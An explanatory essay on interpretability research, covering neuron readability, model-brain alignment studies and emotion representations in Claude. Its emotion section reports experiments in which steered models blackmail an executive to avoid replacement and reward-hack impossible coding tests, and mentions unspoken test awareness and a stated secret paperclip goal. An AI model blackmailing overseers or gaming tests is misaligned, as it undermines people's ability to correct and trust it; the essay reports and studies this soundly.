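Researchers don't simply find what they expect. Lindsey and colleagues were surprised by the rhyme planning, and also by their finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions by default. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress this default. When the team activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays chess.

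A more basic worry is that a method might find meaning where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found apparent brain responses to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several methods for studying AI, including some causal ones, can give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. But the change from Austin to Sacramento is hard to explain as such an accident, because the researchers predicted a specific new answer and the real model gave it.

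### Can people read single neurons?

Researchers began using features because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread such examples. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape found in both.

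Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. He credits the difference to better tools and newer models, but notes that the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job.

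He argues that many apparent mixtures of functions are extensions of one original function. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its two uses were unrelated.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic evidence from another Qwen model. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its specialised MLP blocks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. That test compared passages that activate the neuron with random text, which is easier than telling closely related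 passages apart. The researchers also found some neurons that do several unrelated things.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron promotes the word "John" in answers about two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't rule out neurons that add unrelated concepts at different times.

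Being able to read each neuron wouldn't make the whole network easy to understand. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand under 0.01% of how leading models work.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their prediction error may rise by only 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, because it has so many more in total. Even if every neuron has a clear label, a person trying to follow one prediction in a larger model has more labels to read.

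The choice of text also matters, because a description of a neuron that works on ordinary text may leave out what the neuron does on unusual input. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one purpose of this research is to predict how models will behave in unexpected situations.

Two leading interpretability teams now give less priority to fully explaining models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's team had shifted over the past year from that goal to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic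 Vision for Interpretability*.

### Readable and human-like are different things

A route can be easy to understand even if people don't use it. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the addition neurons is active when an even number plus an odd number gives an odd result. That description is simple, but the model adds by combining such neurons into positions on circles, which people don't normally do. Human routes can also be hard to understand, and neuroscientists can't interpret most of what the brain does.

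Tools that translate activations into language make it especially easy to confuse a familiar description with a familiar process. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the pair scores. The descriptions helped Anthropic find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The descriptions are in ordinary English because the method requires text, so their familiar style is no evidence that the activations work like human thoughts.

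Evidence that a route is human-like requires comparing models with people. For two-step recall, researchers could ask people and models the same questions and see whether both fail on the same combinations of facts, including combinations where they can answer each half separately. For rhymes, researchers could interrupt people at the end of the first line and ask which words they were considering for the end of the next.

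## Do model activations match human brain activity?

When a person and a language model process the same sentence, researchers can partly predict the person's brain activity from the model's activations. The evidence indicates that both carry some of the same information about the text, though the overlap is smaller than early studies suggested. Some have also taken it as a sign that models and brains process language in the same way, but the evidence doesn't establish that.

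### Predicting brain activity from activations

Most studies use an encoding model, a formula that converts a language model's activations into a predicted brain response. People read or listen to a text in a scanner, which records the response of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. Researchers run the same text through the language model and record its activations at one layer. For each voxel, they then find the weights that give the best predictions:

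predicted response = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations for one sentence, while b and the weights stay the same for every sentence. In GPT-2 XL, n is 1,600. With that many weights, the formula can fit a few hundred sentences perfectly without having found anything real. Researchers therefore set aside part of the text and test the formula on that:

score = correlation between predicted and measured responses to the held-out text

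Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model of the text would not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers estimate the highest correlation that any model could reach, the noise ceiling, and divide by it:

brain score = score ÷ noise ceiling

Dividing by the ceiling can make a modest match sound perfect. In the dataset that researchers in this debate have used most, the ceiling is 0.32, so a model with a brain score of 100% has a correlation of about 0.32 with the measured responses and accounts for roughly 10% of their variation.

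An encoding model predicts a voxel's response from whichever parts of the language model's activations help, so the language model could compute many things that have no counterpart in the brain without lowering its score. The score also doesn't show whether the language model uses the information in its activations. For example, if the activations reflect a sentence's length, they will predict any voxel that responds more strongly to longer sentences, even if the language model never uses that length.

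### Comparing two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids fitting weights. Researchers first measure how differently the model responds to each pair of sentences, for example with

distance(i, j) = 1 − correlation between the activations for sentences i and j

They do the same with the brain's responses, which gives two tables of distances. The RSA score is the correlation between the tables. For 243 sentences, each table has 29,403 pairs. An invented example with three sentences shows the idea:

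| Pair | Distance in the model | Distance in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| "The dog barked" and "A puppy yapped" | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| "The dog barked" and "Interest rates rose" | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| "A puppy yapped" and "Interest rates rose" | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The distances differ in size but rise and fall together, so the score is high (0.98). RSA compares only which sentences each system represents as similar. The score doesn't depend on which units carry the information, or on whether the two dog sentences are close because of their meaning or because both begin with an article.

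Neither measure depends on the steps that produced the activations, so two systems that reach the same representation by different algorithms get the same score.

### The founding claims

The best-known study is *The neural architecture of language* by Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021). They tested 43 models, from simple word embeddings to transformers, on three existing sets of recordings from the brain's language network. GPT-2 XL did best overall:

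| Recordings | People | Text | Noise ceiling | GPT-2 XL's brain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 10 | 627 sentences in short passages, read | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Electrodes on the brain | 5 | 52 sentences of eight words, read | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| fMRI | 5 | 8 stories, heard | 0.20 | 32% |

Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with brain scores. Models with higher brain scores were also better at predicting how long 180 people took to read each word of a set of stories. Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language.

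Even before training, with random starting weights, GPT-2 XL had an average brain score of about 51%. A random embedding of the same size scored below 15%, so the number of activations alone could not explain the result. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the transformer's design might itself be somewhat brain-like.

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, tested the idea of prediction more directly. They first asked people to guess each upcoming word of a 30-minute podcast, collecting 50 guesses for each of about 5,000 words. On average, 28% of the guesses were right, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". Words that were easy for people to predict were usually easy for GPT-2 too (correlation 0.79), and the most common human guess matched GPT-2's in 49% of cases.

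Nine people with epilepsy then listened to the podcast, without being asked to predict anything, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. This activity carried information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker began to say it. When GPT-2 guessed the wrong word, brain activity fitted that guess before the word was spoken and the actual word afterwards. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was higher if the word was surprising.

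GPT-2's activations, which reflect the context of each word, predicted brain activity better than GloVe, which gives a word the same embedding in every context. Averaging GPT-2's activations over all the places where a word occurred removed this advantage. Swapping a word's activations between two sentences that contained it, such as two sentences with "monkey", also made the predictions much worse.

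Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and models both predict the next word, register how unexpected it is when it arrives, and represent words in context. But they also wrote that brains and models don't necessarily implement these principles in similar ways. A transformer processes many words in parallel, while the brain processes them largely one at a time, and Goldstein and colleagues thought the brain probably makes its predictions differently.

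### A brain model that contains no words

The strongest criticism of the 2021 study concerns the choice of held-out text. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) first made it in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and extended it in a journal article, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). Idan Blank co-wrote the 2021 study and both critiques.

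Schrimpf and colleagues had used shuffled splits, which assign individual sentences to the training or test set at random. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. If only the third sentence of a four-sentence passage is in the test set, a formula can predict the response to it fairly well by giving something close to the responses to the second and fourth.

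To find out how much this matters, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that uses no information about language. It gives each sentence a code similar to those of neighbouring sentences in the same passage and unrelated to those in other passages. With shuffled splits, this model predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better in all three datasets. It accounted for more than 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained in the passage data, more than 50% in the electrode data and nearly all of it in the story data.

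Contiguous splits solve this problem by holding out whole passages. The wordless model then scores zero because its codes for a new passage have nothing in common with those it was fitted on. GPT-2 XL's score falls but remains clearly above zero, so shuffling accounted for only part of its match with brain activity.

Several conclusions of the 2021 study no longer held without shuffled splits. Among models that take context into account, those that predicted the next word better no longer tended to have higher brain scores. Transformers that read only from left to right, like GPT-2, no longer stood out from other designs. In the passage data, the middle layers of GPT-2 XL went from among the worst with shuffled splits to the best without them. Shuffling can therefore make the wrong layer or model look the most brain-like, which is worse than raising all the scores equally.

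### Position and word rate

Hadidi and colleagues then tried to find out what remained. They built another simple model from two facts: where a sentence or word comes in the text, and how many words the person takes in during each recording. To measure how much of a language model's success this simple model could account for, they used

share accounted for = 1 − (R²(both) − R²(simple)) ÷ R²(language model)

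R² is the fraction of the variation in held-out brain responses that a model explains. Suppose that the language model explains 10% of the variation, the simple model 9% and the two together 10.5%. The language model adds only 1.5 points to the simple one, so the simple model accounts for the other 8.5 of the language model's 10 points, or 85%.

For the untrained GPT-2 XL, position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of the score in every dataset. Feghhi and colleagues explain how a network with random weights can carry this information. One operation in the first MLP layer gives the activations for each token a slightly positive average, so when researchers add up the activations over a sentence, the total grows with the sentence's length. GPT-2 also adds a particular list of numbers at each position in the text. Even if those lists are random, sentences at the same point in different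 passages end up with similar activations. So the untrained model's score is not evidence of a brain-like design, at least in these data.

Simple models also accounted for most of what the trained GPT-2 XL explained. Position, word rate and GloVe together accounted for more than 85% of it in the passage data. Position and word rate alone accounted for more than 80% in the electrode data and nearly 100% in the story data. Adding GPT-2 XL to these simple models significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels in the passage data and 4.7% of electrodes.

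These percentages don't show that the brain responses are trivial. In the electrode data, activity builds up over a sentence, and earlier work linked this to how people put together the sentence's meaning. A signal that rises with word position would predict this activity without explaining it. There are also few recordings, and they are noisy, which puts a model with 1,600 activations at a disadvantage against one with only a few numbers.

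The same overlap makes it hard to tell which aspects of language matter. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (2024) attributes the similarity more to word meanings than to grammar, but it used shuffled splits of the passage data. Using contiguous splits, Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate accounted for about 55% of what GloVe word vectors explained and more than 80% of what a model of sentence structure explained. They concluded that this dataset is a poor choice for separating the effects of meaning and grammar.

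### How far the criticism reaches

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed the article's 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025). He agreed that shuffled splits had undermined core results of the 2021 study, but his main worry was that readers would judge the whole field by this. He listed many studies that had used contiguous splits or tested their models on separate stories.

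Nastase also called the three datasets odd. They are small, and two of them use isolated sentences or short passages, which give a language model little context and may not hold people's attention. The 2021 study also covered only regions that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. An encoding model predicts how responses vary from one sentence to the next, so it has little to predict in a region that is equally active for every sentence.

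A result that doesn't appear in these datasets may therefore still hold in others. Nastase pointed to work by Caucheteux and King, who had found a link between next-word prediction and brain scores in about 100 people. Nastase co-wrote several of the studies he defends, but the published article largely supports him. Hadidi and colleagues checked 28 studies that used other datasets and found only one with shuffled splits. The preprint's abstract attributed the interesting connections in the three datasets largely to "fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". The published version adds that many studies avoid these problems and that the article is not a blanket critique.

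Nastase lists the podcast experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, which he co-authored, among the studies with contiguous splits, but its methods section describes a random split of the words. A random split generally distorts results less with electrode recordings, which this experiment used, than with the slower fMRI scans. It also would not easily explain, on its own, the finding that brain activity before a word fits GPT-2's wrong guesses.

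In another reply, *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) compared 19 language models with three models of similar design trained on protein sequences instead of text. The protein models showed no match with the brain, which suggests that training on language matters. Removing position information from the language models sharply lowered their scores, which Parra took as a sign that sentence structure contributes to the match. But his recordings came from the same passage data, where a sentence's position already predicts brain activity, so we would also expect this drop if position were a confound.

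### Does the match come from prediction?

The brain need not share a language model's objective of predicting text, even when models that predict text well also predict brain activity well. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, found that within a language model, the representations best at predicting future words are worse at predicting brain activity than other representations. They suggest a simpler explanation for the match, which is that a model has to pick up a wide variety of facts about language to predict text, and the brain needs many of the same facts to understand language.

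This explanation fits how the match changes during training. AlKhamissi and colleagues reported in 2025 that models' similarity to the brain's language network peaks fairly early in training, even though the models continue to become more capable afterward. Hadidi and colleagues cite a similar result from Caucheteux and King, in which brain scores eventually stopped tracking next-word prediction during training.

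Since the language network doesn't respond to arithmetic, learning to calculate probably wouldn't make a model resemble it more. Abilities that models develop later might match activity in other parts of the brain, or they might have no counterpart in the brain. Either way, we can learn little from a model's resemblance to the language network about how it does the things that most distinguish today's models from GPT-2.

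A single score can't show which facts about language a model and the brain share. *Back to the Feature* investigates this using electrode recordings of people listening to a story. It separates a language model's activations into features, then looks for the few that best predict each recorded signal. The best-matching features differed between brain regions, and also between activity before and after a word. Studies like this could eventually replace the general claim that a model is brain-like with a list of what it has in common with a given brain region.

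### Matching single units with single voxels

Encoding models and RSA both treat a layer's activations as a whole. The resemblance would be closer if individual units of the model responded to the same things as individual voxels. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia et al., 2026) tested this by rotating the axes of the models' activations.

Suppose a layer has two units, one that tracks the length of a sentence and another that tracks how emotional it is. A rotation of 45° produces two new units, each an equal mixture of length and emotion. The ordinary distances between sentences stay the same, so an RSA score based on them doesn't change. An encoding model can also undo the rotation by adjusting its weights. But if a voxel tracks length alone, the rotation lowers its correlation with the best-matching unit from 1 to 0.71 (if length and emotion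 vary equally and independently).

De Varda and colleagues applied this test to 12 models from six families, using the same passage data as the 2021 study. For each voxel, they found the unit with the highest correlation on some of the passages and measured the correlation again on passages they had held out. They then rotated the model's axes at random and repeated the procedure:

| Experiment | Original axes | Rotated axes | Drop |
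|---|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 | 17% |
| 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 | 27% |

The drop occurred in all 12 models in both experiments, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it is very small. A correlation of 0.07 corresponds to about 0.5% of a voxel's variation, even though the researchers had selected the voxels with the most reliable responses. Most of the correlation remains after the rotation, so the model's own axes contribute only a little to it.

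In every model, the best rotation the researchers found gave a closer match than the original axes. They therefore call the original axes partially canonical, meaning neither arbitrary nor the natural units of language.

Rotation also weakens the match between language models. The average correlation between matched units in Pythia-160M and the other models fell from 0.27 to 0.25. This advantage of the original axes was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training. Since it appears between different models as well as between models and brains, it could arise because any system that learns language finds some of the same distinctions useful.

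A voxel also contains a very large number of nerve cells, so it isn't the brain's equivalent of a unit. A unit that matches a voxel may match the average of many cells that each do something different.

### Training a model to lose its match

The studies so far only observe a match. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) tried to remove it and see what the models lost. The study used three small models (BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B) and fMRI recordings of people reading either a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio show.

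They trained each model further to keep predicting the words of the text while making the readers' brain activity as hard as possible to predict from the model's activations. To do this, they attached a small network to predict the brain responses and adjusted the language model to make that network's predictions worse.

This kind of training could damage a model for reasons unrelated to the brain, so Merlin and Toneva trained a second version with the brain images in scrambled order. They compared the two versions only when both predicted held-out text about equally well and the first had a significantly weaker match with the brain.

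They then ran both versions on more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and discourse. The version without the brain match did worse overall, most clearly on grammar and meaning. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama but just missed significance for GPT-2 with the *Harry Potter* data. Results were inconsistent for the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the match. In the opposite experiment, models trained to match the brain more closely did better than the scrambled version in every setting, but didn't always beat the original model.

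Merlin and Toneva conclude that models need brain alignment for linguistic competence. Their work is the best evidence that the information a model shares with the brain is useful to the model as well as present in it. However, a reader's brain activity depends on the grammar and meaning of the text. Removing everything that predicts this activity from a model will therefore also remove some of its information about grammar and meaning, and the model will do worse on tests of them. This would happen even if the brain and the model used that information in completely different ways.

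The scrambled version doesn't rule this out. Scrambled images have no consistent relationship with the text, so the model has nothing in particular to unlearn. A stricter control would train a model to hide a non-brain signal that depends just as much on grammar and meaning. If that did the same damage, the loss wouldn't be specific to brain signals.

### Stricter standards

A vision model can have a high brain score and still differ from the brain in ways the score doesn't measure. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared many vision models with recordings of people watching videos. When each brain region was considered separately, very different models seemed to match it equally well. The researchers then tested whether a model that matched one region also reproduced that region's pattern of similarity to all the others. These patterns were highly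 stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applies even stricter standards to language models. Its procedure, L-PACT, requires a model to pass several tests at once. The model's predictions must beat those of scrambled and random features and come reasonably close to the agreement between brain recordings. The model must also reproduce relationships between brain signals, and removing a particular mechanism from its activations must worsen the corresponding predictions. None of the 146 final comparisons passed.

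This result deserves less weight than the others. Jia is the only author and devised the criteria himself. A model must pass every test, so one insensitive test is enough to fail it. He reanalysed data that had already been processed, and some comparisons rest on a single independent recording. To check the test of relationships, he also replaced the model's activations with one person's brain recordings. In the podcast data, these recordings failed on all nine summary measures, so a language model's failure there means very little.

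### What a match licenses

A good brain score means that a simple formula can extract from a model's activations some of the information that a person's brain has about a text. That is enough for some purposes, such as working out from a brain recording which word a person is hearing. Researchers doing this can use a language model as a tool whether or not it works like a brain. Höfling and colleagues distinguish this from using a model to explain what the brain computes, which needs stronger evidence.

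The match between model activations and brain activity doesn't show that the two share an algorithm. In Marr's terms, it may show something about what a system represents, but it doesn't show which steps produce and use the representation. A street map contains much of what a taxi driver knows about a city, and someone could use it to predict many of the driver's answers, but the map doesn't plan a route. To compare algorithms, researchers would need evidence about the steps, such as evidence that disrupting the same step in a model and a person leads to the same mistakes.

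Matches between model activations and brain activity are even weaker evidence of shared motives. The people in these recordings were reading or listening, and the researchers mostly analysed brain regions chosen for their response to language. If a reader and a model both represent that a character in a story is hungry, their activity could match well even though neither wants food. To test for shared motives, researchers would have to record people choosing between things they want and compare those recordings with activations from models making similar choices. They would also have to rule out that any match reflected only the wording of the options.

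## Have models taken human motives from human text?

To predict what a frightened or ambitious character will do next, a language model needs information about fear and ambition. Having that information is not the same as being afraid or ambitious, and there is another possibility in between. Take revenge as an example:

- A model represents revenge if its activations carry information about it, as they might when it summarises *Hamlet*.
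- It simulates a vengeful character if it uses that information to write what such a character would say and do.
- Revenge drives the model if it shapes what the model does in general, whatever character it is writing.

A novelist can simulate revenge without wanting any. The distinction between simulating a motive and having one is less clear for a language model, because the assistant that users talk to is itself a character the model has learned to write. If the assistant has access to a computer and the model writes that it deletes a file out of revenge, a real file is deleted.

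Researchers have good evidence that models represent human emotions and that these representations affect what the assistant does. It is much less clear whether a model has anything like a human motive apart from the character it is writing.

### Finding 171 emotions in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. A character in each story felt the emotion, but the story never named it. To find the pattern for an emotion, the team averaged the activations from its stories and subtracted the average for all 171 emotions, much as Lindsey did for bread in his injection experiments. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral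 dialogues, and called the result an emotion vector.

Such a vector might respond only to emotional words, so the team tested it by changing one number in a prompt. In the prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg. The user is equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector seems to track how dangerous the situation is.

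Psychologists often arrange emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are. The direction along which Claude's emotion vectors differ most had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness, and the next had one of 0.66 with ratings of intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since simple word embeddings might show the same arrangement.

The arrangement isn't unique to Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations with pleasantness of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two small open models. One model represented pleasantness most clearly in its early layers and the other only in its later ones, so similar maps of emotion can develop in different ways. Correlations with intensity were weaker and depended on which model had written the stories.

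### What happened when researchers turned up desperation

A model could have a map of emotions without using it. To test whether Claude uses its map, Sofroniew and colleagues first had it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (correlation 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

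The team then steered the model by adding emotion vectors to its activations while it read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point lead means winning about 77% of the time. The team tested 35 vectors, and those with stronger correlations in the first experiment generally had larger effects in the second.

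These were only stated choices. Adding "blissful" to a task's description may also change what the task seems to involve without changing what the model favours in general.

The next experiments tested the model's actions. In one scenario, an AI assistant called Alex reads in a company's emails that the company will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The team used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

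In another experiment, the model had to write code that adds up lists of numbers faster than is realistically possible. All the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so a shortcut formula would pass the tests but fail on other lists. Taking this kind of shortcut is called reward hacking. The table shows how often the model blackmailed Kyle or took the shortcut when the team added or subtracted a vector about 5% as large as a typical activation:

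| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

The effect depended on the emotion. Steering towards "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so neither a general disturbance nor an unpleasant mood explains the increase. Steering slightly towards anger increased blackmail, but steering strongly towards it made the assistant reveal the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage, much as people in a rage can ruin their own plans.

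In a published coding example, a model steered with the desperation vector took the shortcut while its written reasoning stayed calm. The vector therefore does more than make the model write in a desperate style. The example also shows again that a model's account of itself can leave out something that affects its behaviour.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that these vectors are only one of many causes of blackmail and reward hacking. Still, the experiments are strong evidence that the assistant's behaviour depends on representations of human emotion, often in the ways we would expect in a person.

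### How these states differ from human emotions

Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Claude's emotion vectors mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Researchers looked for a more lasting mood by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something else. The classifier did well on similar dialogues, but in ordinary documents the passages that activated it most had little emotional content.

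This doesn't rule out lasting moods. Attention layers can retrieve information from earlier in a conversation as needed, so Claude could behave consistently without keeping an emotion active throughout.

The model also uses the same emotion vectors for whoever is speaking, whether the user, the assistant or a person in a story, and another set for the other speaker. A person can imagine many people's feelings but feels only their own. The team found no emotions reserved for the assistant, though their method could have missed some.

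The researchers call what they found functional emotions, meaning behaviour that resembles that of a person influenced by an emotion and that depends on internal representations of that emotion. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. The neuroscientist Nicole Rust makes a similar distinction in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*. A laptop has memory in the sense that it stores and retrieves information, but nobody thinks it experiences remembering.

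Rust suggests that Claude's emotion equivalents can be useful too. Her example is a coding session in which the "desperate" vector became active as Claude noticed how much of its computing budget it had used, and Claude then decided to be efficient. The researchers observed the vector in this session but didn't manipulate it, so we don't know whether it caused the decision.

### What human drives rest on

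A person's hunger begins with signals from the body rather than with words. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, and fat cells release leptin in amounts that reflect how much energy the body has stored. Both hormones act on the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control eating. A few children are born unable to make working leptin. They are constantly hungry, and leptin injections greatly reduce their appetite without teaching them anything about food.

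Hormones also affect attachment to family. Mammals release oxytocin when they give birth and nurse. In some experiments, injecting it into the brains of female rats that had never had pups made them start caring for other rats' young.

Evolution helps explain why such drives exist. In the 1960s the biologist William Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour helping a relative, even at a cost, if

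r × b > c

Here r is how closely the two are related, b is how many extra offspring the relative gains, and c is how many the helper loses. For full siblings r is ½, so genes for helping tend to spread only when the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. People can love a sister without knowing this rule because they inherit the resulting feelings.

A language model is trained on many descriptions of hunger and family love, but pretraining rewards it only for prediction. The model has no stomach or relatives, and it has no ancestors that survived because they ate. Rust describes human emotion as a gauge from bad to good that people try to keep near good. The gauge helps people survive, but Claude doesn't need to survive in that way.

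The difference is greatest for bodily drives. A character in a story stops being hungry once the text says that she has eaten, but reading doesn't relieve a person's hunger. The difference is smaller for emotions that depend on beliefs. Good news can end a person's desperation, and in the coding experiment, Claude's "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed and less active when the shortcut passed the tests.

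Sofroniew and colleagues expect that models also represent hunger and tiredness, but AI assistants rarely express these outside role play. So a model can represent a drive and write characters who have it, even if the assistant it plays rarely acts on that drive.

### A theory of the assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general explanation for human-like behaviour in AI assistants. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people and fictional humans and robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this theory, we can predict much of what an AI assistant does by asking what its character believes and wants. Marks and colleagues say others proposed the idea before them, and they are unsure how complete it is.

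The theory also predicts how training changes a model. Each example is evidence about the Assistant's character:

new probability of a character ∝ old probability × chance that the character would write this

After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century. To see how this could happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially gives a 1% probability to the Assistant being a 19th-century writer and 99% to it being a modern one. If the 19th-century writer would use such names 60% of the time and the modern one 0.1% of the time, a single example raises the probability of the 19th-century writer to 86%. The same reasoning could explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

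Context changes what an example implies. Marks and colleagues compare a child who is praised for bullying with one who is praised for playing a bully in a school play. Similarly, training a model to write insecure code damages its character much less if the prompts ask for insecure code.

Assistants sometimes describe themselves as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Developers had no obvious reason to train a model to give either reply.

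The motives that models take from text aren't always human. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal of dangerous machines in writing about AI. Claude's training probably didn't reward this goal, so the model probably learned it from such writing.

Evidence also comes from inside models. Researchers at OpenAI found a feature that strongly controlled emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Other researchers found a direction that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. This direction already exists before post-training, and the Assistant lies close to helpful human professionals along it.

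Emotions seem to follow the same pattern. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotions can be detected equally well in models with only pretraining and in their finished versions. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its pretrained version just before each replied. Across emotions, the two versions' activations correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Later training made the Assistant more brooding and gloomy, and less playful and spiteful. The two versions also preferred similar activities, except that the finished model liked harmful ones less.

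This is good evidence that much of what motivates the Assistant comes from pretraining text. But Marks and colleagues point out that the evidence may be biased, because features a model keeps from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, and therefore to notice, than those it develops later.

### Behaviour that fits no character

Some of the mistakes models make don't seem to fit any character. Models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues think that the underlying model was trying to write a sensible assistant character and failed, as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water might have a fictional scientist get it wrong. On this view, the theory predicts that a model's intentions will be human-like, but not its abilities.

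That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If human-like behaviour is put down to the character and strange behaviour to bad writing, almost any behaviour would fit the theory. Experiments that test predictions about which traits an assistant will pick up are more informative.

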